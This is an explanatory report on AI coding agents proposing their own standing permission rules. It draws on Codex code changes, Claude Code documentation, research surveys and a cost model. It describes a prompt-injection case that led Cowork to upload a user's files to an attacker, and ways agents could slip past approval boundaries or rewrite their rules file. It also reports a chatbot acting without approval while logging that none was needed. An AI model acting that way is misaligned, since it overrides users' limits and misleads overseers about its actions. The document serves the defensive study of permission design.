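# Letting an AI agent propose the scope of its own standing permissions

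## What does it mean for a model to propose the scope of its own permissions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on a computer, such as by editing files, running commands, or sending requests over a network. Most agents need a person's permission before taking some of these actions. To reduce interruptions, many let the person grant a standing permission, which also covers similar actions later. In some systems, the model that needs the permission also drafts its terms. A person still has to confirm the draft, but it is unclear how much they are really deciding when they do.

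Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent changes some code and then needs to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows the prompt that appears at this point, with four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to a mode with automatic checks; and no. The asterisk stands for any text. A programmer who picks "don't ask again" approves this test run and saves a rule in a settings file. Commands that begin with `npm test` will then run without asking in every later session anywhere in that project's repository. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model itself may write the proposed rule, and OpenAI's *Rules* advises users to review the suggestion carefully before they accept it.

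### Two decisions in one click

In a tool call, a model writes out a tool's name and inputs, and the program around the model carries out the request. That program also enforces permissions, so the model cannot override them by what it writes. A sandbox is a technically enforced boundary on what an agent's commands can read, change or reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. The question a person then sees is an approval prompt. Saying yes may approve only one action, or it may create a standing permission, which lets later matching actions run without a new prompt. The scope of a standing permission is the set of future actions it covers, and a proposed scope is one that someone or something has drafted for the person to confirm, narrow, widen or refuse.

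Choosing "Don't ask again" allows the current command to run and also determines which commands may run later without approval. The programmer can read the current command and knows what the agent was just doing, but can't review the later commands because they don't exist yet. There is no limit to their number, and the same command may do something different later. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", and an agent that is allowed to edit the project may edit that file.

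Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same problem with tools that run on someone else's server, which can change their behavior after the user has approved them. It also gives an example from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which could reach only a list of approved internet addresses. Anthropic's own address was on the list because the product cannot work without it. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account at that address, and the upload passed every check. Anthropic's engineers concluded that an entry on such a list is better understood as "a capability grant", since it permits everything the address can be used for.

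Mistakes about scope are also harder to notice. A wrong decision about a single command tends to have a visible result, but the sign that a standing permission is too wide is that no prompt appears, which is what the person wanted.

### Who can draft the scope

There are five candidates for writing a scope down before anyone confirms it:

- The user can write the rule from nothing.
- Fixed program code can derive it from the command, for instance by keeping the first two words.
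- The product's designers can offer a fixed menu, such as "once", "always" and "never", of the kind familiar from phones.
- The acting model, whose own action needs the permission, can draft it. Codex went from program code to this arrangement in January 2026, with a change to *codex-execpolicy* whose author, Dylan Hurd, summed it up as "let's let the model decide for us".
- A second model, which has no part in the task, can draft it.

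A scope is model-drafted if either kind of model wrote it. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built an access-control system for agents that offers several of these arrangements as settings. When the agent lacks a permission, it can ask the user to grant one ("Ask") or look for a way around the blocked resource ("Skip"). In "Infer" mode, a language model works out the permission, and the user must approve it before it takes effect. In "YOLO" mode, the permission takes effect without the user's approval. Sharma and Grossman rate hand-made permissions with Ask or Skip as the most secure combination.

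*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It sorts them by how users specify a policy, how the system derives its internal policy from that specification, and how it enforces the result. The derivation step is the one relevant to a model drafting its own permissions.

| How the internal policy comes about | Proposals | Who drafts the scope |
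|---|---|---|
| The system uses the user's own choice exactly | 9 | The user, or the designer of a menu |
| Fixed program code translates the user's choice | 2 | The user, with program code |
| An AI model translates the user's explicit rule | 4 | The user, then a model |
| An AI model predicts the policy from the request or context | 7 | A model |
| No derivation at all | 1 | Nobody |

AC4A has three of these routes, so it counts three times. By these labels, a model writes or translates the policy in ten of the 21 proposals, so model drafting is already common in research. But no separate row covers policies that a model drafts and a person then confirms. Five of the proposals that predict a policy also give users no way to specify one.

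Six proposals take rules in plain language, five offer a fixed menu, three use security labels, two use structured rules and one accepts arbitrary code. Twelve enforce permissions at least partly with ordinary program code, which treats the same call the same way every time. Others use an AI model as a judge, or enforcement code that an AI model writes, and three ask the user as decisions come up. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, two of them only between sessions, so a user who confirms too wide a scope may be unable to narrow it.

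Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four offered fixed menus, and ChatGPT's agent mode offered nothing. The products were generally better than the research systems at letting people change their settings afterwards, though Cowork gave no way to revoke access to a folder. But they tended to leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could hardly see or steer. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", the researchers repeatedly saw it create an email draft without asking, and its log marked the action as needing no approval.

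### The case for a model's draft, and the alternatives

The argument for having a model draft permissions starts from how poorly people write them unaided. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that nobody can list every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals come up along the way, and that formal policy languages are too difficult for most users. A model already working on the task can name the family of commands it is about to need. A rule that fits those commands then spares the user many pointless approval prompts.

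A model's proposed permissions don't have to be very good to improve on the rules people write for themselves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which comes close to allowing any program. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants mostly set their own rules to "ask", so they still had to make the decisions while the agent was running, and they then approved many actions outside their original requests.

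Letting a model propose its own permissions conflicts with the principle that no single party should control the whole of a sensitive process. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces this principle to accounting and warns that adding a second model may not satisfy it, because agents that approve one another's requests can end up approving their own. Trębacz and colleagues give a reason for separation that is specific to agents. Developers optimize the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". Sharma and Grossman note that an outsider may also influence the proposal through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model reads.

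Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, give the objection its most careful form. Their setting is the dataspace, a system in which companies exchange data under contracts that software enforces. They hold that an agent should be subject to the rules and never their author. By "author" they mean the party whose act makes a rule binding, so an agent may still write the text. Their design prevents an agent from putting a rule into force, but the agent can still influence what an honest human approver puts into force. They tested the extent of that influence with 90 single edits to a sample agreement, 75 of which changed what the agreement permitted or required. Six of those 75 only reclassified a data field, without changing the policy's wording, and an automatic comparison of the old and new policy text did not flag them. An approver who read only the wording would presumably have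 missed them too.

So the two camps are closer than they look. Both can accept a model drafting its own permissions if a person makes the draft binding. They disagree about how much the person's approval should count when a model chose the wording, which is mostly an empirical question.

Another approach is to remove the person from most of these decisions. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate agent judges each action that would cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven, and only three of those denials lead to a question to the user. Anthropic also made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker blocked 89%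 of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give good grounds to doubt that this makes scopes unnecessary. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks for which they had a list of the targets each agent was allowed to touch. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from old experiments but does not say whose. The agent tries to delete another user's files, and the checker approves. Across the tasks, the three products' checkers let through 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Stronger checking models did not fix this. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

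Nearly all of these actions, 132 of 143, broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the miss rates dropped to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The added sentences came from the same answer key that graded the actions, so these results are for a user who states the limits perfectly. They are consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because a checker can often detect that a command is dangerous from the command itself but can't infer from it that the user wanted a colleague's files left alone. Someone still has to write that limit down, which leaves open the question of who drafts the scope.

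Wang and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion. They say that a user's intent can only come from the user, so people have to stay involved in the decision. They support this with a count of 21 products from April 2026, none of which relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. The releases from OpenAI and Anthropic have since weakened that evidence, but the argument does not depend on it.

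The remaining alternative is containment, which means limiting what the agent can reach so that each act needs less scrutiny. Anthropic reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Containment is probably the least controversial proposal, and it makes the problem much smaller. But someone still has to set the sandbox's boundary, as the Cowork case shows, and standing permissions often work as exceptions to it. In Codex, for example, an "allow" rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

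### Measuring what the person contributes

Measuring how much a person's approval is worth requires distinguishing acceptance as is from a meaningful edit. Acceptance as is means confirming a proposal without changing it. A meaningful edit changes which future actions the proposed scope covers, and the amount of text changed is a poor guide to whether it does. In Claude Code, `ls *` and `ls:*` match exactly the same commands, so swapping one for the other is not a meaningful edit. Deleting the space in `ls *` is a meaningful edit, because `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

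It is tempting to read a high rate of acceptance as is in one of two ways: the proposals are good, or nobody is looking. The rate alone cannot tell these apart. Suppose a share *g* of proposals is well drawn, and a person accepts well-drawn ones with probability *a* and badly drawn ones with probability *b*. The acceptance rate is then

$$A = g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reader (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) who sees 97% good proposals, or from someone who approves 97% of proposals whether or not they are good, when four in ten are bad. The value of *b* distinguishes the two cases. To estimate it, a researcher has to know which proposals are bad, either by planting some or by judging them independently.

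For single actions, *b* can vary widely even when approval rates are similar. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment paid testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the test cases and the people differ, but nobody could have guessed so large a gap from the approval rates.

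It is also ambiguous when users make few meaningful edits, because the prompt may not let them. In *Antigravity CLI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes an agent that needed to run `npm run test`. The tool offered to allow the command once, or to allow `npm run`, which covers every script in the project, for the session or permanently. It didn't offer what the user wanted, which was to allow `npm run test` permanently.

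## How does a coding agent draft a standing rule for its own commands?

The Antigravity user wanted a three-word rule, but the tool would only write a two-word rule. OpenAI's Codex had the opposite problem at first, because its program code proposed rules that were often too long to be of much use. In January 2026, its developers had the model draft the rules instead. Codex is open source, so the record of its code changes shows how they did this, what they told the model, and what they had to fix in the following weeks.

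### When program code wrote the rule

In earlier versions of Codex, the model could request approval only for the current command and could not suggest anything about later ones. *gpt 5 codex prompt*, a set of instructions for an earlier model, told it to set a flag when a command needed escalated permissions (in practice, to run outside the sandbox) and to add a one-sentence explanation. The instructions stated that approval prompts hold up the user's work, but they also told the model "Do not let these settings or the sandbox deter you" from attempting the task.

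In December 2025 Codex added prefix rules, which are standing permissions for every command that begins with a given sequence of words. The change that added them, *whitelist command prefix integration in core and tui*, gave the approval prompt four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again this session; yes, and don't ask again for commands with this prefix; and no. The plain "yes" was preselected, so pressing Enter approved only that one command. The session option covered only identical commands run from the same folder.

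The "prefix" in the third answer was the whole command. If the agent wanted to compile a Rust project with `cargo build`, the proposed rule was `cargo build`. That works well because the rule also covers `cargo build --release` and any other variant with extra words at the end. But when the agent wanted to create a file with `touch allow-prefix.txt`, the proposed rule was `touch allow-prefix.txt`, so creating a file with a different name would bring up a new prompt.

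It is hard to draft a standing rule with a simple formula, because the part of a command that stays the same varies in length. In a note attached to *Execpolicy quickstart* (2025), Codex developer Michael Bolin describes writing a rule by hand for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, and then having Codex run `gh pr view 7888 --json title,body,comments`. The rule worked because it kept only the first three words. For `cargo build` the right number is two, and for the testing tool `pytest` it is probably one. Code that always keeps two words would shorten Bolin's command to `gh pr`, which also covers merging the change. A language model was trained on a lot of documentation for tools like these, so it has a fair chance of correctly identifying which words name the operation and which are details of a single run.

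As a second limit, the December version offered no standing permission for commands made of several parts, such as `cargo build && echo ok`, where `&&` runs the second part only if the first succeeds. According to a comment in the code, scripts like this shouldn't be allowed by prefix.

### From the model's request to a saved rule

The change of 28 January 2026 replaced the mechanical derivation with a field in which the model writes its own proposal. The change's description in *codex-execpolicy* contains one sentence of reasoning and, on testing, only the statement that it was "tested locally". So apparently no one published a comparison of the model's drafts with the mechanically derived ones.

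Suppose a user asks Codex to get a web project running, and the agent tries `npm install` to download the libraries the project depends on. Codex turns network access off by default, so the command fails. What follows goes like this:

1. The model issues the command again and sets a field called `sandbox_permissions` to say that it needs to run outside the sandbox.
2. In a second field, `justification`, it writes a short question for the user, such as "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?"
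3. It may fill in a third field, `prefix_rule`, with a list of words. Here that would probably be `npm` and `install`.
4. Program code checks the draft. It can pass the draft on, drop it, or put a rule of its own in its place.
5. The user sees the command and the question, plus an option to save the rule if there is one to save.
6. If the user takes that option, Codex runs the command, adds the rule to the current session and writes it to a file for later sessions.

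The instructions tell the model not to message the user before it asks for approval. This keeps the interruption short, but the user and the model don't discuss the rule's scope first, so the user can learn about the rule only from the approval prompt.

The model can also express much less in a rule than a person who writes one by hand. Codex's rule language lets a person write a rule that allows a command, asks about it or forbids it. They can also list alternatives for a word, attach a reason, and add example commands that the rule must or must not match. OpenAI's engineers use some of these features themselves. *Running codex safely* shows a rule that allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, with a note that this is for read-only inspection, and another that allows three ways of looking at a server cluster with `kubectl`. But the model's field accepts only a flat list of words, and the result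 is always an "allow" rule. So the model can't propose a rule for "view or list, but nothing else". It would have to pick one of the two, or propose `gh pr`, which would also allow merges.

### What the instructions ask for

The model's standing instructions include guidance on scope. Under this guidance, a good prefix lets the model carry out similar requests in future without asking again, and it should be "categorical and reasonably scoped to similar capabilities". The model should also rarely put the entire command into the field, which is what the December code used to do.

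The model must never propose a prefix rule for a destructive command like `rm`, which deletes files, or for a command that uses a heredoc, which feeds several lines of text (often a whole script) into a program.

Hurd (2026), in *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak*, revised this passage on 4 February, a week after the handover. The revision added a warning against "overly broad prefixes that the user would be ill-advised to approve", with `python3` as an example, and made the proposal optional by changing "suggest" to "optionally suggest". Under the first version, the model always had to use the field when it reran a command that the sandbox had blocked. After the revision, only the justification is still compulsory.

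The second edit, which makes the field optional, may be the more important one. It lets the model request approval for a single action without proposing a standing rule. If the field were required, the model would propose a rule even for a one-off command, and the user would have to judge a standing permission that nobody needed. The change came with no figures on how often models leave the field blank.

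The instructions have two competing aims. A rule is meant to avoid asking the user again, and a broader rule does this better. The rule should also be "reasonably scoped", but the instructions don't define what is reasonable, and the two Python prefixes they mention are extreme cases. The wording about what a user would be "ill-advised to approve" is also a little odd, because the model is supposed to protect the user from a bad decision about the model's own proposal. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the developers didn't expect users to catch every bad rule.

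### What program code does with the draft

Instructions can fail, so Codex also checks each draft in code. The checks as they stood in late February 2026 drop a draft in four situations:

- The draft is empty.
- It is on a list of banned prefixes. `python -c`, which runs whatever Python code follows it, is one of them. The name of the relevant test refers to an "exact" banned prefix, which suggests that a longer draft beginning with the same words would get through.
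- A saved rule already matches the command. This applies whether the saved rule allows the command, forbids it or calls for a prompt, so the model can't use a proposal to talk the user out of a rule that already exists.
- The draft would not have approved the command that the user is looking at.

*fix(core) Filter non-matching prefix rules* (Hurd, 2026) added the last check on 20 February. Hurd explained that the model then in use, GPT-5.3-Codex, "really likes to write complicated shell scripts" and would propose a rule that covered only part of the script. A user who accepted such a rule would reasonably have expected no more prompts for that script, but would have seen the same one the next time it ran.

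To see how the check works, take a command that Codex can split into parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $r$ be the drafted prefix. Codex has built-in checks that apply when no saved rule matches, and $h(c_i)$ is their verdict on part $i$. Since the code has already dropped drafts for commands that match a saved rule, a draft survives if, for every part,

$$r \text{ is a prefix of } c_i \quad \text{or} \quad h(c_i) = \text{allow}.$$

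This test sets a minimum breadth for a rule but no maximum. Removing words from the end of a draft leaves it matching everything it matched before, plus other commands, so any shortened version of a passing draft also passes unless it is on the list of banned prefixes. For example, `npm` passes wherever `npm install` does. The test ensures that the proposed rule covers the command on the screen, but it doesn't stop the rule from being too broad. Apart from the banned list, preventing that depends on the model's judgment and then the user's.

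Codex has a firmer limit for internet addresses. Since late February 2026, it has also saved users' decisions about network hosts as standing rules, but its code blocks rules for broad wildcards such as `*`. "Too broad" is easier to define for hosts than for commands.

### A command that installs and deletes

One of the tests that Hurd added shows what happens when the check fails. The agent wants to run this:

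```
cargo install cargo-insta && rm -rf /tmp/codex
```

The first part installs a developer tool, and the second deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. The model proposes the prefix `cargo install`. This is decent by the standard of its instructions because it names a category of command, leaves out the particular tool, and doesn't include `rm`.

Codex splits the command at the `&&` and tries the draft on both parts. It covers the first. It doesn't cover the second, and the built-in checks won't allow a forced deletion without a prompt, so the code drops the draft. It then falls back on a rule of its own, built from the part that caused the prompt. The user gets an offer to save this rule:

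```
rm -rf /tmp/codex
```

So the model had followed the ban on proposing rules for `rm`, but the fallback code proposed one because the ban exists only in the model's instructions.

The test runs with the sandbox off, where the built-in checks allow `cargo install`, so only the deletion triggered the prompt, and a rule for the deletion would stop the prompt from coming back. The rule is broader than it looks. It names a single temporary folder, but as a prefix rule it approves any command that starts with the three words `rm -rf /tmp/codex`. Because `rm` accepts a list of things to delete, `rm -rf /tmp/codex /home/ana` would delete a user's home folder without a prompt. To see this, a person would have to know both how `rm` reads its arguments and how Codex matches rules.

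Another of Hurd's tests produces the reverse problem, a rule that hardly any other command will ever match. The agent creates a file with `touch`, then writes a word into it with `echo` and the `>` symbol. The model proposes a rule for `touch`. This time Codex apparently can't split the script into plain commands, because of the `>`, and treats it as one block. The proposed rule doesn't match the block, so the code drops it and offers a rule containing the entire script. The test confirms that the script then runs a second time without a prompt.

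Hurd wrote that the change would cause "more instances of overly-specific suggestions", but judged the result clearer for users. That seems a fair trade if the alternative is an offer that doesn't do what it appears to do. But the change brings back the December problem for exactly the sort of command this model tended to write, and it means that fallback code, not the model, writes some of the rules Codex offers. Both kinds of rule reach the approval prompt through the same data field, which holds only the rule's text and no record of its source. Anyone measuring how users respond to the model's proposals would first have to separate the two.

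### What the user can do with the offer

The terminal menu of December 2025 did not let users edit the prefix in a proposed rule. When the user accepted the rule, the menu sent it back unchanged and Codex saved it. Hurd's February tests show the same pattern. To narrow a rule, a user had to either approve the single command and then write a narrower rule in the file by hand, or save the proposed rule and correct it afterwards.

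Codex's menu let the user accept a proposed rule only as written. The underlying program saves whatever rule comes back with the user's answer, so a different interface could let the user edit the rule first without much other work.

Codex's activity log is also of limited help. The December change made it distinguish between a user who approved a command once and one who also saved a prefix, so one could work out how often users accept the offer. The log doesn't show which rules they accepted, because its entries have fields for the tool, the call, the decision and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration, but none for the rule itself.

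### What an accepted rule covers, and for how long

Codex compares a rule with a command word by word, from the left. A rule for `gh pr view` covers any pull request number and any options after those three words. A rule for `git status` would not match `git -C /srv/app status`, which shows the status of a different folder, because the option comes before `status`. A rule for `git push` covers `git push --force`, which can overwrite other people's work on the server. Because options usually come late in a command, a rule tends to cover the dangerous variants of a command but miss harmless rearrangements.

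For a script with several parts, Codex checks each part and applies the strictest result, so a rule that forbids `rm` still works when `rm` appears inside a longer script. Until a fix in early December 2025, a saved rule allowing one command in a chain could also let an unlisted command through. For example, if a made-up command `apple` was on the allowed list, `apple | rm -rf ./` would run without any check on the deletion. Since the fix, the built-in checks also examine any part that no rule covers.

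That fix narrowed what existing rules permitted without changing the rules themselves. Other changes have widened it. viyatb-oai's *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix* made Codex recognize a program inside a heredoc, so a saved rule for `python3` came to cover whole scripts fed to Python that way. It also made Codex treat `bash` and `/bin/bash` as the same program for approvals. Both aims are reasonable, and the change kept the existing prompts wherever Codex couldn't be sure how to read a command. But the scope of a standing permission depends on the matching code as well as the words of the rule, and the user who confirmed the rule doesn't get another prompt when the code changes.

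An accepted rule goes into a file called `default.rules` in the user's own Codex folder. In the tests of December 2025, the saved line looked like this:

```
prefix_rule(pattern=["echo", "hello"], decision="allow")
```

The line has no date, project or expiry. It also leaves out the model's question to the user, although rules have been able to include a reason since January 2026. A user who opens the file six months later will find a list of permitted prefixes with little to show what each was for. Codex loads every rule file in that folder when it starts, so a rule accepted during a throwaway experiment also applies the next day in a company's main code base.

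Two things reduce this risk. A stricter rule always overrides a looser one, so a user whose rules require a prompt for `git push` will still get one after accepting a broad "allow" rule for `git`. *Execpolicy quickstart* also describes a command that shows how a set of rules would treat a given command, so a careful user can test a rule before saving it by hand.

Codex is also designed to stop the agent from writing rules without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets the agent write only inside the current project and in temporary folders, and a `.codex` folder inside the project stays read-only. The agent would therefore have to leave the sandbox to edit the rules that control when it may leave. This protection depends on the rules already accepted, since an "allow" rule for a general-purpose file tool such as `cp` would let the agent replace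 the rules file.

### Asking for less

A prefix rule grants more access than some of these requests need. In the `npm install` example, the agent needs the network, but the rule it proposes also lifts the sandbox's other restrictions on the command. In late February 2026, Codex's developers began work on a finer alternative, which lets the model ask for a particular extra permission, such as writing to one folder, while the command stays inside the sandbox. They planned to make such permissions lasting later.

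By July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* also described profiles, in which a user specifies in advance which files the agent may read or change and which internet addresses it may reach. The example profile lets the agent write to the project but denies it access to any file ending in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords. A narrow denial like this applies even when a broader rule makes the surrounding folder readable.

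It is easier to predict what a profile will allow than what a prefix rule will, because a profile describes resources and a prefix rule describes the text of commands. The meaning of "may write to this folder" is fairly easy to state, but it is much harder to say what every command beginning with `make` will do. However, someone has to write the profile before the work starts, and the prefix proposal was meant to spare the user that job.

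### Claude Code's version

Claude Code's "don't ask again" option also saves standing rules, but it differs from Codex's arrangement in several ways, most clearly in where it stores the rule. A shell rule saved in Claude Code applies only within one project, while a rule for `npm test` saved in Codex would also apply in projects whose test scripts the user has never seen.

The rules are patterns with wildcards. An asterisk at the end makes a rule much like a Codex prefix, but according to Anthropic's documentation, an asterisk can also go in the middle, as in `git * main`, which covers both `git checkout main` and `git merge main`. This gives people who write rules by hand more flexibility. The documentation warns against relying on patterns to restrict a command's arguments. For example, a rule meant to limit the download tool `curl` to one website fails to match if an option comes before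 the address. As in Codex, a rule that denies a command overrides one that allows it.

The two products differ most in how they handle compound commands. Both split the command and require every part to pass, but Codex looks for one rule that will settle the whole prompt, while Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Separate rules avoid the awkward fallback in Hurd's test, where a proposal about installing turned into one about deleting. But a single keystroke can create several standing permissions, and the user has to consider the scope of each.

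It is less clear who writes the scope in Claude Code than in Codex. Anthropic documents the rule that a user gets but explains little about how the product chooses the words before the asterisk. Users extracted prompts from versions released in 2025, including one for a separate, smaller model that took each shell command and returned its prefix. For example, it reduced a `git commit` command with a particular message to `git commit`. The acting model supplied the command but had no field for proposing a rule. These prompts suggest that a model drafted Claude Code's scopes in 2025, but not the one carrying out the user's task. The current version may work differently, and ordinary program code could produce a rule like `npm test *` just as easily.

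Having a second model draft the rule reduces the concern that the acting model's pressure to finish the task will influence the rule. But if the second model sees only the text of one command, it has to guess which commands the agent will need next.

Neither product's rules control what a program does once it is running. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, list as a common misunderstanding the belief that a rule denying `rm -rf` means the agent can never delete the user's files. The agent could still delete them with a few lines of Python, which the rule would not match.

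## How broadly should one approval generalize?

Suppose an agent asks to run `git push origin fix-login`, which uploads a set of code changes named `fix-login` to a shared server, and the user says yes. That approval is compatible with a standing permission for this exact command, for any `git push`, for every `git` command, or for anything the agent runs in a terminal. It gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another, so whoever drafts the scope has to choose on other grounds.

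Some products decide in advance how broadly an approval applies. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, the open-source agent OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries, written by a language model, that lists how many words of a command to keep for each program, such as two for `git` and three for `npm run`. When a user picks "always allow" for one commit, OpenCode saves `git commit *`. This is quick and predictable, but the saved rule is the same for a student with a practice project and a company that publishes whatever reaches its server. For the upload above, the rule would be `git push *`, which also allows forced uploads that overwrite other people's work.

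### Weighing prompts against harm

One way to compare scopes is to estimate what each would cost over some period, such as the next three months. For a scope $S$,

$$C(S) = c\,q(S) + h\,u(S).$$

Here $c$ is the burden of answering one approval prompt, and $q(S)$ is the number of prompts that would remain. $u(S)$ is the expected number of unwanted actions that the rule would allow without a prompt, and $h$ is the average harm from one of them. An unwanted action is one that the user would refuse if they understood it. Widening the scope never increases $q(S)$ and never decreases $u(S)$, so the question is whether having fewer prompts is worth the added risk.

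As an invented example, suppose an agent will issue 200 `git` commands that need approval over the next three months. Of these, 110 are uploads (`git push`), including 10 that repeat the exact command the user has just approved. Each prompt costs 50 cents of the user's time. A rule for the exact command lets no unwanted actions through. A rule for `git push` lets through 0.01 on average, or roughly a 1 in 100 chance of a bad forced upload. A rule for all of `git` lets through 0.1 on average, because it also covers commands that discard unsaved work.

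| Rule | Prompts left | Cost of prompts | Unwanted actions | Total if harm is $100 | Total if harm is $2,000 | Total if harm is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin fix-login` | 190 | $95 | 0 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| `git push` | 90 | $45 | 0.01 | $46 | $65 | $245 |
| `git` | 0 | $0 | 0.1 | $10 | $200 | $2,000 |

A rule for all of `git` is cheapest if an unwanted action does less than $500 of harm. Between $500 and $5,000, a rule for `git push` is cheapest, and above $5,000, a rule for the exact command is. Only the harm estimate changes between columns, and it depends on facts that a model drafting the rule may not have seen, such as whether backups exist and how many colleagues use the server.

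Underestimating the harm costs more than overestimating it. A user who expects $100 of harm when the truth is $20,000 will choose `git` and face an expected cost of $2,000 instead of $95. A user who makes the opposite mistake pays $95 instead of $10. Doubt about the harm is therefore a reason to approve a narrower scope. If there is a 90% chance that the harm is $100 and a 10% chance that it is $20,000, the expected harm is $2,090 and `git push` is the best choice, even though `git` would have been better nine times out of ten.

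Experience will tend to make users underestimate the risk of a broad rule, because they see the benefit the same afternoon, when the prompts stop, while the harm is rare and comes late. If unwanted actions happen independently, about 90% of the people who choose `git` will see none in three months, and about two thirds will see none in a year, so the rule will seem to them to have no downside. When something does go wrong, the cause is an approval that the user gave months ago and has probably forgotten.

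The formula so far assumes, generously, that the user stops every unwanted action when prompted. If the user stops only a share $d$ of them, the rest would have gone through even without the rule, so the harm that a rule adds is $d\,h\,u(S)$. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. With $d = 0.136$, the rule for all of `git` remains cheapest up to about $3,700 of harm, and a rule for the exact command is cheapest only above about $37,000. A narrow rule therefore does little to protect the people who read prompts least carefully.

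The share $d$ probably isn't fixed either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often produces fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too rarely leaves old permissions in place. A very narrow rule can therefore backfire by generating so many prompts that users stop reading them. A better rule would remove the pointless prompts and keep the useful ones.

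### Widening one dimension at a time

Prefix rules are a poor way to control how broadly an approval generalizes, because the only adjustment is how many words to keep. Shortening the example rule to `git push` removes prompts about the branch name, which hardly matters, but also prompts about `--force`, which matters a great deal.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that can widen a permission in one respect and keep it narrow in others. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as email and file systems. Many agents offer only "allow once" and "always allow" for these tools, and "always allow" covers every use of the tool. A user who chooses "always allow" when an agent asks to search one folder also lets it search the whole machine.

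ConLeash sits between the agent and the tools and translates each call into a boundary with four parts:

- **Input location** ($l_i$): where the data comes from.
- **Output location** ($l_o$): where the data goes.
- **Sensitivity** ($\tau$): whether the data is sensitive, which Li and colleagues label "tainted" or "untainted".
- **Effects** ($E$): what the call does, out of reading, writing, deleting, executing a program and starting a new process.

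There are six kinds of location. Three are nested on the user's computer: an exact item, its parent folder, and the whole machine. Two are networks, internal and external. The last is the agent's context, meaning the text currently available to the model.

Boundaries have an order, written $\sqsubseteq$, which can be read as "is no wider than". For locations, exact $\sqsubseteq$ parent $\sqsubseteq$ local, and internal network $\sqsubseteq$ external network. The agent's context is comparable only with itself. Sensitivity and effects follow set inclusion, so {read} is narrower than {read, write}. To compare a call with a saved rule, let $a_1, \dots, a_4$ be the four parts of the call's boundary and $b_1, \dots, b_4$ the matching parts of the rule's. The rule contains the call exactly when

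$$a_k \sqsubseteq b_k \quad \text{for every } k = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

The order is only partial, since permission to read any local file and permission to write to one particular file don't contain each other. Some of the ordering is also debatable. Permission to send data to the public internet automatically covers internal network addresses, although a company's internal services may well be more sensitive.

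When the agent makes a call, ConLeash goes through these steps:

1. It translates the call into a boundary.
2. It checks the user's fixed prohibitions, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". If the call breaks one, ConLeash blocks it whatever else the user has approved.
3. It finds every saved rule whose boundary contains the call and keeps the narrowest. If these agree, their verdict stands.
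4. If no rule contains the call, or the narrowest ones disagree, it asks the user and offers scopes of different widths.
5. It saves the answer as a new rule. If the call runs, it also updates its record of which data is sensitive, so that a sensitive file remains sensitive after the agent compresses it into an archive.

ConLeash is unusual in letting the narrowest rule decide. A narrow approval survives a later, broader refusal unless the user has made the refusal a fixed prohibition. In Claude Code, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, however specific either is, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

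#### A file-reading example

Suppose the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`. ConLeash translates this into ⟨exact, context, untainted, {read}⟩, which means that ordinary data moves from one particular file into the agent's context and nothing changes on disk. No rule covers the call yet, so ConLeash prompts the user and can offer to allow this file alone, everything in `/project/src/lib/`, or everything under `/project/src/`. If the user picks the `lib` folder, the input location broadens from "exact" to "parent", with a pattern that names the folder, and the other three parts stay the same.

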